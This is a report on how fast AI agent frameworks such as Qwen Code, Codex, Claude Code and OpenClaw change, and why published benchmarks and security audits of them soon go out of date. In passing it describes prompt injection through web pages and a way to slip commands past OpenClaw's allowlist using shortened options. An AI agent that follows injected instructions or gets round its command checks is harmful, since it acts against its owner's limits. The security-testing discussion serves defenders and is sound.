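# Why security and capability assessments of AI agent frameworks go out of date quickly

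## What an agent framework is and how it is assessed

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. That software is the agent framework. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, keeps a record of the work, and applies the user's limits. Researchers and developers also call it a harness, a scaffold or a runtime. The makers of many popular frameworks publish new versions several times a week. Most people who want to know how capable or safe a framework is cannot test it themselves, so they rely on a test or audit that someone else ran on one version.

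Qwen Code, Alibaba's framework for programming work, shows how published tests can lag behind the software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, reports tests of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, ending with version 0.10.3. Version 0.10.0 dates from about 9 February 2026, according to *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.10.0* on NewReleases, a service that tracks software releases. NewReleases listed version 0.19.7 as an hour old on 7 July and had reached version 0.23.2 by 9 September. A developer who consulted the paper that September, and whose own copy had kept up with the releases, was reading about software from roughly seven months earlier. The developer's copy could have been updated automatically. The paper includes a sample session on version 0.18.1, already newer than any version tested, which shows a notice of an update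 installed without any action by the user.

### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. The framework turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Users add their own plugins and tools and choose settings such as the model, how long it reasons and which actions need approval. All of this runs in an environment, which is a machine with its files, network connection and logged-in accounts. The model, framework version, settings, plugins, permissions and environment together make up a configuration, and each test result comes from one configuration.

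Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. Codex does not send the model that sentence alone. It first assembles a much longer prompt, which includes:

- general instructions written for the particular model;
- descriptions of the available tools, among them one that runs shell commands and one that keeps a plan;
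- a message about the sandbox, meaning the limits on which files a command may change and whether it may use the network, with rules on when to ask the user for permission;
- any standing instructions from the user;
- the current folder and the type of command shell.

The user's sentence comes last in the prompt. The model replies with a request for a tool call, in this case the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends it all back to the model. The model might next request an edit, then a command to check it. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message to the user, for example that the diagram is in place. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it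 grows past a set length.

Much of what the model reads on each pass comes from files that ship with Codex: the instructions for each model, the descriptions of the built-in tools, and the wording of the sandbox message. A new version of Codex can change any of these, as well as how much of the history is kept when it is shortened and which commands run without approval. After such changes, the same model responds to a different prompt, and its replies have different effects.

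The limits on an agent also depend on its configuration. The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching outside tools to agents, must enforce their own limits. A security test of Codex without such tools therefore leaves a good part of some users' installations untested.

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the framework, the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every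 later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every conversation. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The API, through which other programs reach the same models, was unaffected, so a test that called the models directly during those weeks would have missed the problem.

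### The frameworks under discussion

The main coding frameworks are Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. All except Claude Code are open source.

Much of the security evidence, though, concerns OpenClaw, a general personal assistant. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by 26 August 2026 its repository on the code-hosting site GitHub had about 388,000 stars (user bookmarks), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The owner writes to OpenClaw through a messaging service such as Telegram, Discord or Slack. OpenClaw passes the message to a model and carries out the resulting tool calls on the owner's machine. Those calls can reach the command shell, the file system, a web browser and the messaging accounts themselves, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw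 AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). A call that runs outside the sandbox has full access to the machine's files and processes. Third parties also write "skills" for OpenClaw, which are files of instructions that the framework loads into the prompt at the start of a session and treats as trusted.

The project has had several names, so early assessments of it may use an older one. Suwansathit and colleagues say it was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, but the README's change history, which Willison (2026) went through, begins with the name Warelay on 24 November. The name became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot (at first in capitals) on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. According to OpenClaw's own history, the project dropped the name Clawdbot because of a trademark request from Anthropic.

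### Benchmarks, audits and advisories

A capability benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of tasks an agent can complete. The tasks in the Qwen Code experiment came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from Python projects that human reviewers had checked for clarity. The agent receives a report and a copy of the project from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A script then applies the patch in an isolated container and runs the project's tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. Some benchmarks also record how many tool calls the agent makes or how many tokens it uses. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill. These results depend on both the model and the framework, even where a leaderboard lists only the model.

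Security testers work on a running agent. They might hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection, and measure how often the agent follows them. Auditors instead read the source code for places where its checks fail, and list the weaknesses they find, usually with the severity and code location of each. OpenClaw, for example, compares the text of a proposed command with a list of permitted ones before running it. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that many command-line programs accept shortened forms of their options, so the same command can be written in a way that the check does not recognise.

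A security advisory describes only one flaw, the versions that contain it and the version that fixes it. Auditors' findings often become advisories, as do reports from individual users and researchers. Because an advisory lists the affected versions, a user can check in a minute whether it applies to an installed copy, which is seldom possible with a benchmark score or an audit report. A copy outside the range of every published advisory may still have undiscovered or unannounced flaws.

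### From the tested version to the reader

An assessor has to start by choosing one version of the framework and testing only that, because if the software changed partway through, it would be unclear which version the results applied to. The finished assessment describes that version, while the developers keep changing the framework.

Testing also takes time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 50 tasks twice on each of 35 releases, a total of 3,500 runs, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The runs could have taken up to about 24 days if done one after another. Writing up the results and getting them through review takes more time.

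A security assessment usually has a further stage, private disclosure. The auditor reports the flaws to the maintainers and withholds the details while they prepare a fix, because earlier publication would help attackers exploit the flaws. When this works as intended, the repaired version is available before the audit is published, so the audit describes a version that its most careful readers have already replaced.

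The review lag is the time between an assessor choosing which version of a framework to test and a reader using the result. The assessor can shorten the lag before publication by testing and writing faster, but nobody controls how long after publication the result is used. A result that was two weeks old when it was published may be a year old when someone cites it in a purchasing decision.

### Automatic updates and version numbers

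Whether the reader's own copy changes during that time depends on how it updates. According to Anthropic's setup guide, a standard installation of Claude Code checks for updates when it starts and at intervals while it runs, installs them in the background, and switches to the new version at the next start. By default, users get every release as it ships. They can instead choose a "stable" channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions, or turn updates off. Staying on one named version, known as pinning, can prevent a user from running a newly launched model, because the model can require a newer version of Claude Code. People who installed Claude Code through a package manager, a general tool for installing software, don't get automatic updates unless they set them up, and with some package managers they must update by hand.

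OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*. Once the owner turns it on, it waits for current work to finish and counts down one minute before installing a new version. If the work is still running after 15 minutes, it installs the update anyway. OpenClaw's *Release channels* lists four channels: stable releases for ordinary users, a slower "extended-stable" line, beta versions for testing, and the developers' current working copy. Only the extended-stable line never updates automatically. When the owner updates OpenClaw, many plugins update right after the core program, so one command can change two parts of the configuration.

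Version numbers identify the software an assessment covers, provided the reader knows how to interpret them. Claude Code's simply count upwards. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists 2.1.113 on 17 April 2026 and 2.1.114 the next day. In many projects, a change in the last number means a small fix and a change in an earlier number means something larger. But developers apply that convention loosely, especially before version 1.0, and a small change in the number doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

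OpenClaw's version numbers are based on the date, but they are easy to misread. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a version number consists of the year, the month and a count of releases within that month. Version 2026.8.1 is therefore the first release in the August 2026 series, and it came out on 30 August. An earlier edition of the *Release policy* used the day of the month as the last number, so a version ending in 4.1 referred to 1 April. OpenClaw dropped that scheme when it changed its release process in June 2026.

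Versions whose last number is 33 or higher belong to the extended-stable line, where a higher number does not mean newer features. OpenClaw's *Extended stable releases and maturity scorecards* explains that the first such release, 2026.6.33, is version 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later releases. An auditor who tested 2026.6.11 would find most of the same code in 2026.6.33, although the version numbers don't show this.

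OpenClaw does not replace published versions, and every fix gets a new version number. An assessment that gives the full number therefore identifies the framework's code exactly, but readers also need to know which model, plugins and settings the assessor used.

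## How often agent frameworks change

How soon a tested version goes out of date depends on how often the developers replace it. The fullest count comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, in the same paper as their tests of 35 Qwen Code releases. They gathered GitHub records from March 2025 to February 2026 for five open-source agent frameworks and, for comparison, two older programming tools, VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) and GitHub CLI (which gives access to GitHub from the command line). They counted releases and commits (single recorded changes to the code) and measured how long proposed changes spent in review.

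| Project | Releases in the period | Releases per week | Commits per release | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 716 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 3 hours |
| Codex | 518 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 3 hours |
| Gemini CLI | 330 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 4 hours |
| Qwen Code | 288 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 18 hours |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 4 hours |
| VS Code | 40 | 0.8 | 421.4 | under 1 hour |
| GitHub CLI | 33 | 0.6 | 52.2 | 39 hours |

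All five frameworks launched during the period, so each one's weekly rate is measured from its first release. Codex had been out for 293 days and OpenHands CLI for 90.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the most active frameworks release 13 to 28 times as often as the comparison tools. The low figure is for Qwen Code compared with VS Code, and the high figure is for OpenCode compared with GitHub CLI. OpenHands CLI releases only about twice as often as VS Code. OpenCode had 136 releases in July 2025, its busiest month, which is more than four a day.

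Agent framework developers published a release after every 7 to 14 commits on average, compared with 52 for GitHub CLI and 421 for VS Code, so their changes went out sooner. The frameworks don't stand out for the amount of work, though. VS Code's developers made 47.9 commits a day, more than OpenCode's 34.2, and they had the shortest reviews of all seven projects.

Programmers who build their own agents often start from a library of parts. Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026), in *SelfHeal*, report that LangChain, the most popular library, had over 65 new versions in 2024 and over 45 in 2025. LlamaIndex, the second most popular, went from over 140 to over 60. Both had slowed to about one version a week by 2025, so frameworks may change less often as they age, though two libraries are weak evidence for that. Even the slower pace causes trouble for people who build on these libraries. Wang, Xu and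 colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, found that version conflicts and compatibility problems affected more than 23% of the 1,575 agent projects they examined on GitHub.

The repository study covered coding frameworks but not OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers release several versions a week, usually with security fixes, according to *Constant patching* by the German technology site heise. The site told readers that there were too many updates for it to cover each one. By 26 August 2026 the project had more than 80,000 commits on GitHub, an average of about 290 a day over nine months, which is six times the rate at VS Code.

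### Stable releases and test builds

Most people who use a framework install only its stable releases. Developers also publish nightly builds, which are snapshots of that night's code, and previews of the next stable version. Ben Sghaier and colleagues don't say whether their release counts include these test builds, and the 13-to-28-fold figure depends heavily on whether they do.

To choose Qwen Code versions for their experiment, the researchers searched the package registry and excluded previews and nightly builds. They found 35 stable releases from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, and eight earlier ones that they could not use. That makes about 43 stable releases in 201 days, or 1.5 a week. The other 245 or so of the 288 releases must have been test builds.

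Gemini CLI's figure has a similar explanation. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes a schedule in which an automated process publishes a nightly build every day. Each Tuesday, the engineer on duty promotes the current preview to stable and the latest nightly build to preview. Each of these releases has its own entry on GitHub, so the schedule alone produces nine a week, one of them stable. Patches could account for the remaining 1.3. The same code change can appear in several nightly builds, then a preview, then a stable release, all of which are counted separately. Google seems to have kept to the schedule. Each weekly release raises the middle part of the version number by one, and the preview of 13 October 2026, 68 weeks after the first release, was 0.65.0, according to Google's *Preview release* (2026).

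Codex publishes even more test builds for each stable version. Changelogs.info's *Codex CLI* (2026), a page that tracks the project, listed only two stable versions among the 30 latest releases on 2 March 2026, and three among the 30 latest on 30 April. If one release in twelve is stable, the rate of 12.4 releases a week includes about one stable release. The version numbers suggest a somewhat faster pace. Codex went from 0.106.0 on 26 February to 0.169.1 on 18 November, the date given in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That is about 1.7 numbered versions a week, though the figure is approximate because OpenAI sometimes skips a number or adds a patch. In September, Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI* recorded an eleventh test build of version 0.154.0 just before the stable release, and then three test builds of 0.155.0 within a day.

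The study counted 40 releases of VS Code, one of its comparison tools. During the study period, Microsoft published a new stable version of VS Code each month and followed it with small corrections. Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) lists two such updates, 1.108.1 and 1.108.2. Twelve monthly versions with two or three corrections each come to about 40 releases, so the study's total can't include the daily test builds, called Insiders, that Microsoft also publishes. The study therefore compared nearly every build of Gemini CLI, Codex and Qwen Code with only the stable releases of VS Code.

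These three frameworks publish between one and two stable releases a week, at most about twice VS Code's rate of 0.8. OpenCode could be an exception, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues don't say how many of its 716 releases were stable.

Even that gap has since narrowed, as VS Code, the study's example of ordinary software, has taken on both the release schedule and the functions of an agent framework. Microsoft moved it from monthly to weekly stable releases in March 2026, as Thurrott's *Visual Studio Code Moves to a Weekly Update Schedule* (2026) reported. GitHub (2026) described the schedule as still in force in its summary of the May releases. By 4 November VS Code had reached version 1.145, according to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which makes 34 versions in about 34 weeks. The first weekly release added a setting for how much an agent may do on its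 own, and in May Microsoft gave agents their own window.

### How many releases fit into a review lag

A reader can estimate how many releases they have missed by multiplying the releases per week by the review lag in days and dividing by seven. For Codex and a lag of 90 days, this gives 12.4 × 90 ÷ 7, or about 159 releases. The table gives the result for each project, first with the study's counts and then with stable releases only.

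| Project | All counted releases in 90 days | Stable releases in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 231 | unknown |
| Codex | 159 | 13 to 21 |
| Gemini CLI | 132 | 13, plus patches |
| Qwen Code | 129 | 19 |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | at most 19 |
| VS Code | 10 | 10 (13 since March 2026) |
| GitHub CLI | 8 | at most 8 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for most readers, since few Codex users would have installed more than about 20 of the 159 releases that came out in 90 days. Published research usually lags by more than 90 days, though. In the earlier example, a developer in September 2026 was reading about a version of Qwen Code from February. At 1.5 stable releases a week, about 45 had come out since that version, some 30 of them before the paper appeared.

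Counting only stable releases doesn't reduce the amount of change, because each one contains more commits. The study reports 13.8 commits per release for Qwen Code, but the project's 3,990 commits come to about 93 per stable release. Gemini CLI's developers made 21 commits a day, so a weekly stable release contains almost 150.

Commit counts are a poor way to compare projects because developers divide up their work differently. Codex has about one commit for each proposed change that its developers accepted, while Qwen Code has more than eight. A fairer measure is the share of a project's history that falls within the lag. Qwen Code was 201 days old at the end of the study period, so a 90-day lag would cover 45% of its history. VS Code had been available for more than ten years, so the same lag would cover about 2%. This measure gives a better reason than the raw release count to expect assessments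 of agent frameworks to age quickly, because much of the software is still being written while the assessor works on it.

Nor does every release affect an assessment. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists eight stable versions from January 2026, up to 0.87.0. Version 0.84.0 added some data fields and gave the build process more time to finish, and an auditor could safely ignore it. Several of the others changed things that a security tester would look at:

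- Version 0.79.0 closed a way around settings that an organisation imposes on its users.
- Version 0.81.0 made Codex ask before running unsafe commands on Windows when it is supposed to be in read-only mode.
- Version 0.85.0 changed how the Linux sandbox restricts commands on machines that lack one of the usual isolation features.

Developers can also reverse a change almost immediately. Version 0.105.0 of Codex, from 25 February 2026, included a change to make skills that run shell commands trigger a request for approval. OpenAI reversed it the next day in version 0.106.0. A tester could have described this behaviour correctly on 25 February, but the description would not have applied to the version that most users would install that week.

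Some changes matter only on certain machines. Before version 0.80.0, Codex had stopped passing some of the user's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) to the commands it ran. Programs that needed those settings to find the right system libraries, notably those that use a graphics processor, became more than ten times slower. OpenAI credits a user's detailed investigation with finding the cause. A benchmark of ordinary bug fixes, run on a machine without a graphics processor, might well not have revealed the problem. Like the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, this fault was in the framework, not the model.

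### Changes that arrive without a new version

A user who refuses all framework updates can still end up with a different agent, because the rest of the configuration can change separately.

Developers of plugins and outside tools publish updates on their own schedules, so a tool's code may have changed since a user approved it. Kan, Luo and colleagues reported in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (November 2026) that in all seven frameworks they examined, a tool's approval could stay in force after its code had changed.

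The model can change too, even when its name stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming work, it announced that it would regularly update the version behind that name. Someone who repeated a test a few months later with the same framework and model name could have been testing a different model, and couldn't have known from the name. Ben Sghaier and colleagues avoided this problem by running an open model on their own server, where nobody else could replace it, but an assessor of a commercial product usually can't do that.

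A framework's default model can also change at different times for different users. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2-Codex and made it the default for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. API users got the new default only in January, with version 0.81.0. Until then, two users with unchanged settings could have had different models, depending on how they signed in. Readers of a test report that lists only "Codex with default settings" could not tell which model was tested.

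Companies can also switch features on and off from their own servers without changing the version number, which lets them give a feature to some users before others. For example, since version 0.86.0, programs that connect to Codex have been able to turn off web search, or signal that they are eligible for it, to match what OpenAI calls "server-side rollout controls". Web search affects security because it exposes agents to prompt injection.

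Employers have similar powers. Version 0.77.0 of Codex let an organisation restrict which sandbox modes its staff may use, and version 0.78.0 let it send such requirements to Macs through its device-management system. An administrator can tighten or loosen an agent's limits on every machine at once, in an afternoon, without installing anything new. Such a change could matter more than a dozen releases to an assessment of how Codex behaves at a particular company.

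An agent's own memory is harder to track. Codex can keep notes from earlier sessions and look them up in later ones. In version 0.106.0, OpenAI changed how Codex discards old notes and had it choose which notes to use based partly on how often they had been useful before. The notes differ between users and grow with use, so two people on the same version, with the same model and settings, may get different behaviour after six months of work. An assessor normally starts with a clean installation, so the results describe an agent with no memories. Saved permissions can build up in the same way. Version 0.105.0 began storing users' approvals for network access.

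Google made the most drastic change, to Gemini CLI. On 18 June 2026, the program stopped answering requests from free users and people with personal Google AI Pro or Ultra subscriptions, and Google directed them to a new program, Antigravity CLI. Google promised in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) to carry over the most important features, such as skills and extensions, but warned that the two programs would not match completely at first. Companies with a licence and people with paid API keys could continue as before. Gemini CLI stopped working with the affected users' accounts even if the copy on their computers had not changed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues published their study of five frameworks the following month.

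Google still publishes new versions of Gemini CLI for its remaining users. In the notice above the October preview, Google warns them that it has not optimised the program for Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newer models, and recommends Antigravity to anyone who wants to use that model. Benchmark results for Gemini CLI with an older model would be little help in predicting how well it works with Argon.

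### Why the pace is high

Agent frameworks change often partly because releases now take so little work that developers have little reason to save up fixes for a monthly release. In the Gemini CLI project, a developer who has fixed a bug in the main code can comment "/patch" under the accepted change. Scripts then copy the fix into the current stable and preview versions and open new proposals for review. Once a developer accepts those, other scripts run the tests, build the program, publish it and write the release notes.

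Competition gives companies a reason to use that freedom. The five frameworks in the repository study include products from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which use them to show off their own models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, described the February 2026 launch of OpenAI's Codex desktop app as a move in the company's growing competition with Anthropic. Companies also update their frameworks when they release new models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2-Codex together with Codex version 0.74.0, and version 0.106.0 added GPT-5.3-Codex to the list of models for API users. These examples don't prove that competition sets the pace, since OpenClaw began as one person's weekend project and changes faster, by number of commits, than any of the commercial products.

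Code written by AI is a bigger reason for OpenClaw's fast pace of change. Its maintainers told GitHub that they faced thousands of proposed changes and bug reports, and that some contributors had several hundred proposals open at once. Those contributors ran what maintainer Josh Lehman called "automated software factories", which searched the project for problems to fix. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, calls the resulting proposals "prompt requests". Many of the accepted first contributions came from non-developers who had asked an agent to solve a problem of their own. The maintainers also use AI to review the code.

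Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that AI reviewers also help explain the short review times at the frameworks they studied. They may be right, but their figures can't confirm it, because VS Code had the shortest reviews, while reviews at Qwen Code, itself a coding agent, took 18 hours.

Users keep reporting bugs for developers to fix. Gemini CLI received 44 bug reports and requests a day during the study period, OpenCode 31 and Codex 19. OpenCode's users filed 3,103 reports and requests in January 2026, and the project ended the period with almost 4,000 unresolved. Bug fixes made up about 30% of all commits across the frameworks. As long as the backlog keeps growing, developers will have more changes to make.

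Security flaws are the most urgent of these bugs. OpenClaw needs wide access to other programs to be useful, and heise points out that new combinations of programs keep producing new risks. In its examples, certain requests sent through Telegram could overload the system, and poorly checked attachments in iMessage let attackers run their own commands. Each fix for such a flaw needs a new version, so an audit that uncovers many flaws hastens the replacement of the version it examined. heise advises OpenClaw's users to check for updates regularly, if not daily, and to install them at once, so users who follow that advice will rarely be running a version that anyone has had time to audit.

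## Tests of successive versions with the model held fixed

A new release makes an earlier assessment out of date only if it changes something that the assessor measured. Researchers can check for such changes with a version sweep, running the same tests on successive versions of a framework with the same model. Any lasting difference in the results then comes from the framework. Researchers have done this with Qwen Code and OpenClaw and, on a smaller scale, with Claude Code.

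### The Qwen Code experiment

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the most versions, running 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice on each of 35 stable releases of Qwen Code. They chose the tasks to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty, judged by how long a human engineer would need: 20 tasks of under 15 minutes, 25 of up to an hour and five of up to four hours. The model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from the family Alibaba designed Qwen Code for.

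On average, the agent resolved 30.5% of the tasks, with a range from 23% for the worst release to 39% for the best. One of the earliest releases, 0.0.14, had already reached 39%. The researchers tested for a trend with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if every release does better than the one before, −1 if every release does worse, and near 0 if there is no pattern. They found ρ = 0.208, with p = 0.231, which means that if the order of the releases made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 23% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that newer releases resolved more tasks.

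Average token use per task rose by 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The trend was strong (ρ = 0.743, p < 0.0001). It held when the researchers compared each task only with its own average across all versions, so a few tasks with unusually high token use can't explain it.

Part of the increase came from the text at the start of each task, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which grew by about 8%. The agent also took 18% more turns. Each turn resends the whole history, so if every turn adds the same amount of text, 18% more turns means about 39% more tokens. Combined with the longer starting text, that makes a rise of at most 50%, so something else, perhaps longer tool results, probably accounts for the rest.

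The agent used 2.7 times as many tokens on failed tasks as on resolved ones. The researchers suggest that it recognised a correct fix quickly, but kept editing and testing without progress on tasks it couldn't solve.

The researchers left out version 0.0.11 because a bug had cut off much of the agent's access to its tools. People who installed that version still had the bug, and including it would probably have widened the range of scores. The ten-minute limit on each run could also have lowered the later releases' scores, since those releases took more turns.

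### An update that raised token use by half

Version 0.1.4 used the fewest tokens of any release, at 216,600 per task. Version 0.1.5 came out one day later and used 329,900, or 52% more. Tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per task. Both versions resolved 26% of the tasks, so users who paid by the token paid more for no measurable improvement.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the increase to two of the six sets of changes that the developers had accepted for version 0.1.5. One rewrote the tools the agent uses to search a project's files. The other changed how the framework formats the results of tool calls before passing them to the model. Both passed every automated check. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, which check whether the parts of the program work correctly, but none of them runs the agent on sample tasks or limits the tokens it may use. The researchers suspect that the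 project lacks such tests because they would be too costly for software that changes so often.

Token use rose again, and by more, in version 0.3.0, from 259,000 tokens per task in version 0.2.3 to 599,600. This time the resolve rate rose too, from 26% to 33%. The release contained the largest single change in the study, 14,550 added lines that let other programs exchange data with Qwen Code as it runs. It also added support for more languages, which put extra text into the system prompt.

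The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. Version 0.5.1 of Qwen Code resolved 34% of the tasks, up from 27% for version 0.5.0, and the researchers think a five-line change to the default sampling settings may have helped. These settings control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Qwen Code supplies them, so they could vary between releases even though the model did not.

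The paper's trends across all 35 releases are more reliable than its figures for individual releases, some of which are inconsistent. It reports the token increase in version 0.1.5 as 52% in one place and 139% in another, though only 52% fits the token counts. It also gives two resolve rates for version 0.5.0, 27% and 32.5%.

### Which parts of the framework carry most risk

Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the framework into ten components, assigned every changed file to one or more of them, and looked for correlations between the changes and the test results. They consider two components especially risky. The first is the code that formats requests to the model and reads its replies. Releases that added more code there, relative to what they removed, tended to resolve fewer tasks than the release before (ρ = −0.336, p = 0.049). The second is context management, which controls how much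 of the history the model receives. Releases that expanded it tended to use more tokens.

The researchers found that changes to plugin support and to the security code posed the least risk to benchmark results. They did not test whether the security fixes made the agent harder to attack.

This ranking is plausible, since the two risky components control what the model reads, but the statistics behind it are weak. The researchers analysed ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes in two ways, which makes up to 540 combinations. If they tested all of these, chance alone would produce about 27 results with p below 0.05, more than the 11 they list. An assessor could reasonably start with the components the researchers flag, but shouldn't skip the others.

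### Whether the swings exceed chance

The same version can score differently on a second attempt because the model chooses its words partly at random. In the Qwen Code experiment, the two runs had the same outcome for 87.7% of tasks, which the researchers took to confirm that the differences between versions came from the framework. They also found no significant difference between the first runs as a group and the second runs (p = 0.478). But noise that raised some versions' scores and lowered others' would tend to cancel out in that comparison, so it can't show whether a 16-point gap is larger than chance would produce.

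The agreement rate allows a rough check, which is not in the paper:

1. If the agent resolves a task with probability q, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, so the average of q(1 − q), which is the variance of a single result, is 0.123 ÷ 2, or 0.0615.
2. Each version's score is the average of 100 results (50 tasks, two runs each). Its variance is therefore 0.0615 ÷ 100, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of that, about 2.5 percentage points.
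3. Among 35 scores that differ only by chance, the gap between the highest and the lowest is about 4.2 standard errors on average, or about 10 points.

Under these assumptions, chance would produce a gap as wide as the observed 16 points in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. For 16 points to be a typical result of chance, the two runs would have had to disagree on about 29% of tasks. Some of the differences between versions were therefore probably real. A standard deviation of about 3 points in the versions' true resolve rates would fit the result.

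The calculation assumes that the two runs were independent, that all versions were about equally noisy, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the researchers ran both attempts at a version close together, a temporary server problem could have affected both, and the real noise would be larger than the agreement rate suggests. The calculation also applies only to these 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate of how well a version would do on similar tasks.

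Even if the overall range is real, most single steps can't be distinguished from noise. The difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers call the 7-point rise from version 0.5.0 to 0.5.1 the largest improvement between consecutive releases, but chance alone would produce roughly one rise of that size in 34 steps, so the five-line change may have had no effect.

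*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a similar amount of noise. Liu and Han repeated runs of several models and frameworks on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified without changing anything. At the median, 13% of tasks had a different outcome the second time.

### Four releases of OpenClaw

Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, tested four OpenClaw releases from March to June 2026 on 68 office-style tasks, such as deciding whether a supplier's request is safe to act on. Xiao ran each task three times with each of four models on each release, for a total of 3,264 trials.

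Whether the result is correct counts for 65% of a trial's score, and how the agent got there, for example whether it consulted the required documents, counts for 35%. Xiao then deducts up to 30% by default for wasted tool calls and reduces the score for unsafe actions, to zero if they are critical. The table gives the overall score for each model and release, from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is how many scenarios the agent passed in all three trials, which Xiao calls strict reliability.

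| Model | 2026.3.24 | 2026.4.21 | 2026.5.26 | 2026.6.11 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.681 (29) | 0.653 (22) | 0.675 (27) | 0.662 (28) | 0.028 (7) |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 0.660 (24) | 0.650 (23) | 0.648 (24) | 0.641 (22) | 0.019 (2) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.667 (27) | 0.647 (27) | 0.670 (28) | 0.643 (27) | 0.027 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.639 (20) | 0.614 (15) | 0.666 (25) | 0.639 (19) | 0.052 (10) |

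DeepSeek-V4-Flash varied most across releases. Its score varied by up to 0.0519, and its strict reliability by up to 10 of the 68 scenarios. The largest gap in score between two models on the same release was 0.041. A buyer who chose between these models using results from one release could have chosen differently a month later.

Xiao does not report repeating the full test on an unchanged release, so the table can't show directly how much of the variation is noise. The paper does report how much scores varied between trials for the models on its leaderboard, and a rough calculation from those figures suggests that chance alone would produce a range 0.013 to 0.025 wide across four releases. Three of the models had ranges within or just above that, while DeepSeek's was at least twice as wide as chance would suggest.

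The pattern across the models is better evidence of a real effect. All four scored lower on the April release than on the March one, and lower on the June release than on the May one, whereas noise would normally push different models in different directions. By an analysis of variance on the 16 scores, also not in the paper, differences between releases as consistent as these would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The effect was small, about 0.02 from one release to the next, and most of the April loss had disappeared by the May release. If Xiao tested each release with all four models at about the same time, the cause could also be something other than OpenClaw, such as a change at the companies that host the models.

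### A year of Claude Code releases

For a comparison over a longer period, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 45 hard tasks in Claude Code 1.0.100, from 1 September 2025, and in version 2.1.263, which came out about a year later. The newer version passed 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs, and the older one passed 34.

A year of development made no detectable difference to the number of tasks passed but more than doubled the cost. The old version cost $0.73 per task, 44% as much as the new one, mainly because it did not turn on extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes before it answers) by default. In the Qwen Code experiment, which used a much weaker model, costs also rose while results stayed flat.

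With only 45 tasks, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. A result of 34 out of 45 is compatible with a true pass rate between 61% and 86%. The two versions may also have solved slightly different tasks. Their outcomes differed in 12 of 135 comparisons, while repeated runs of the new version differed from each other in 6 of 135.

### The same model in different frameworks

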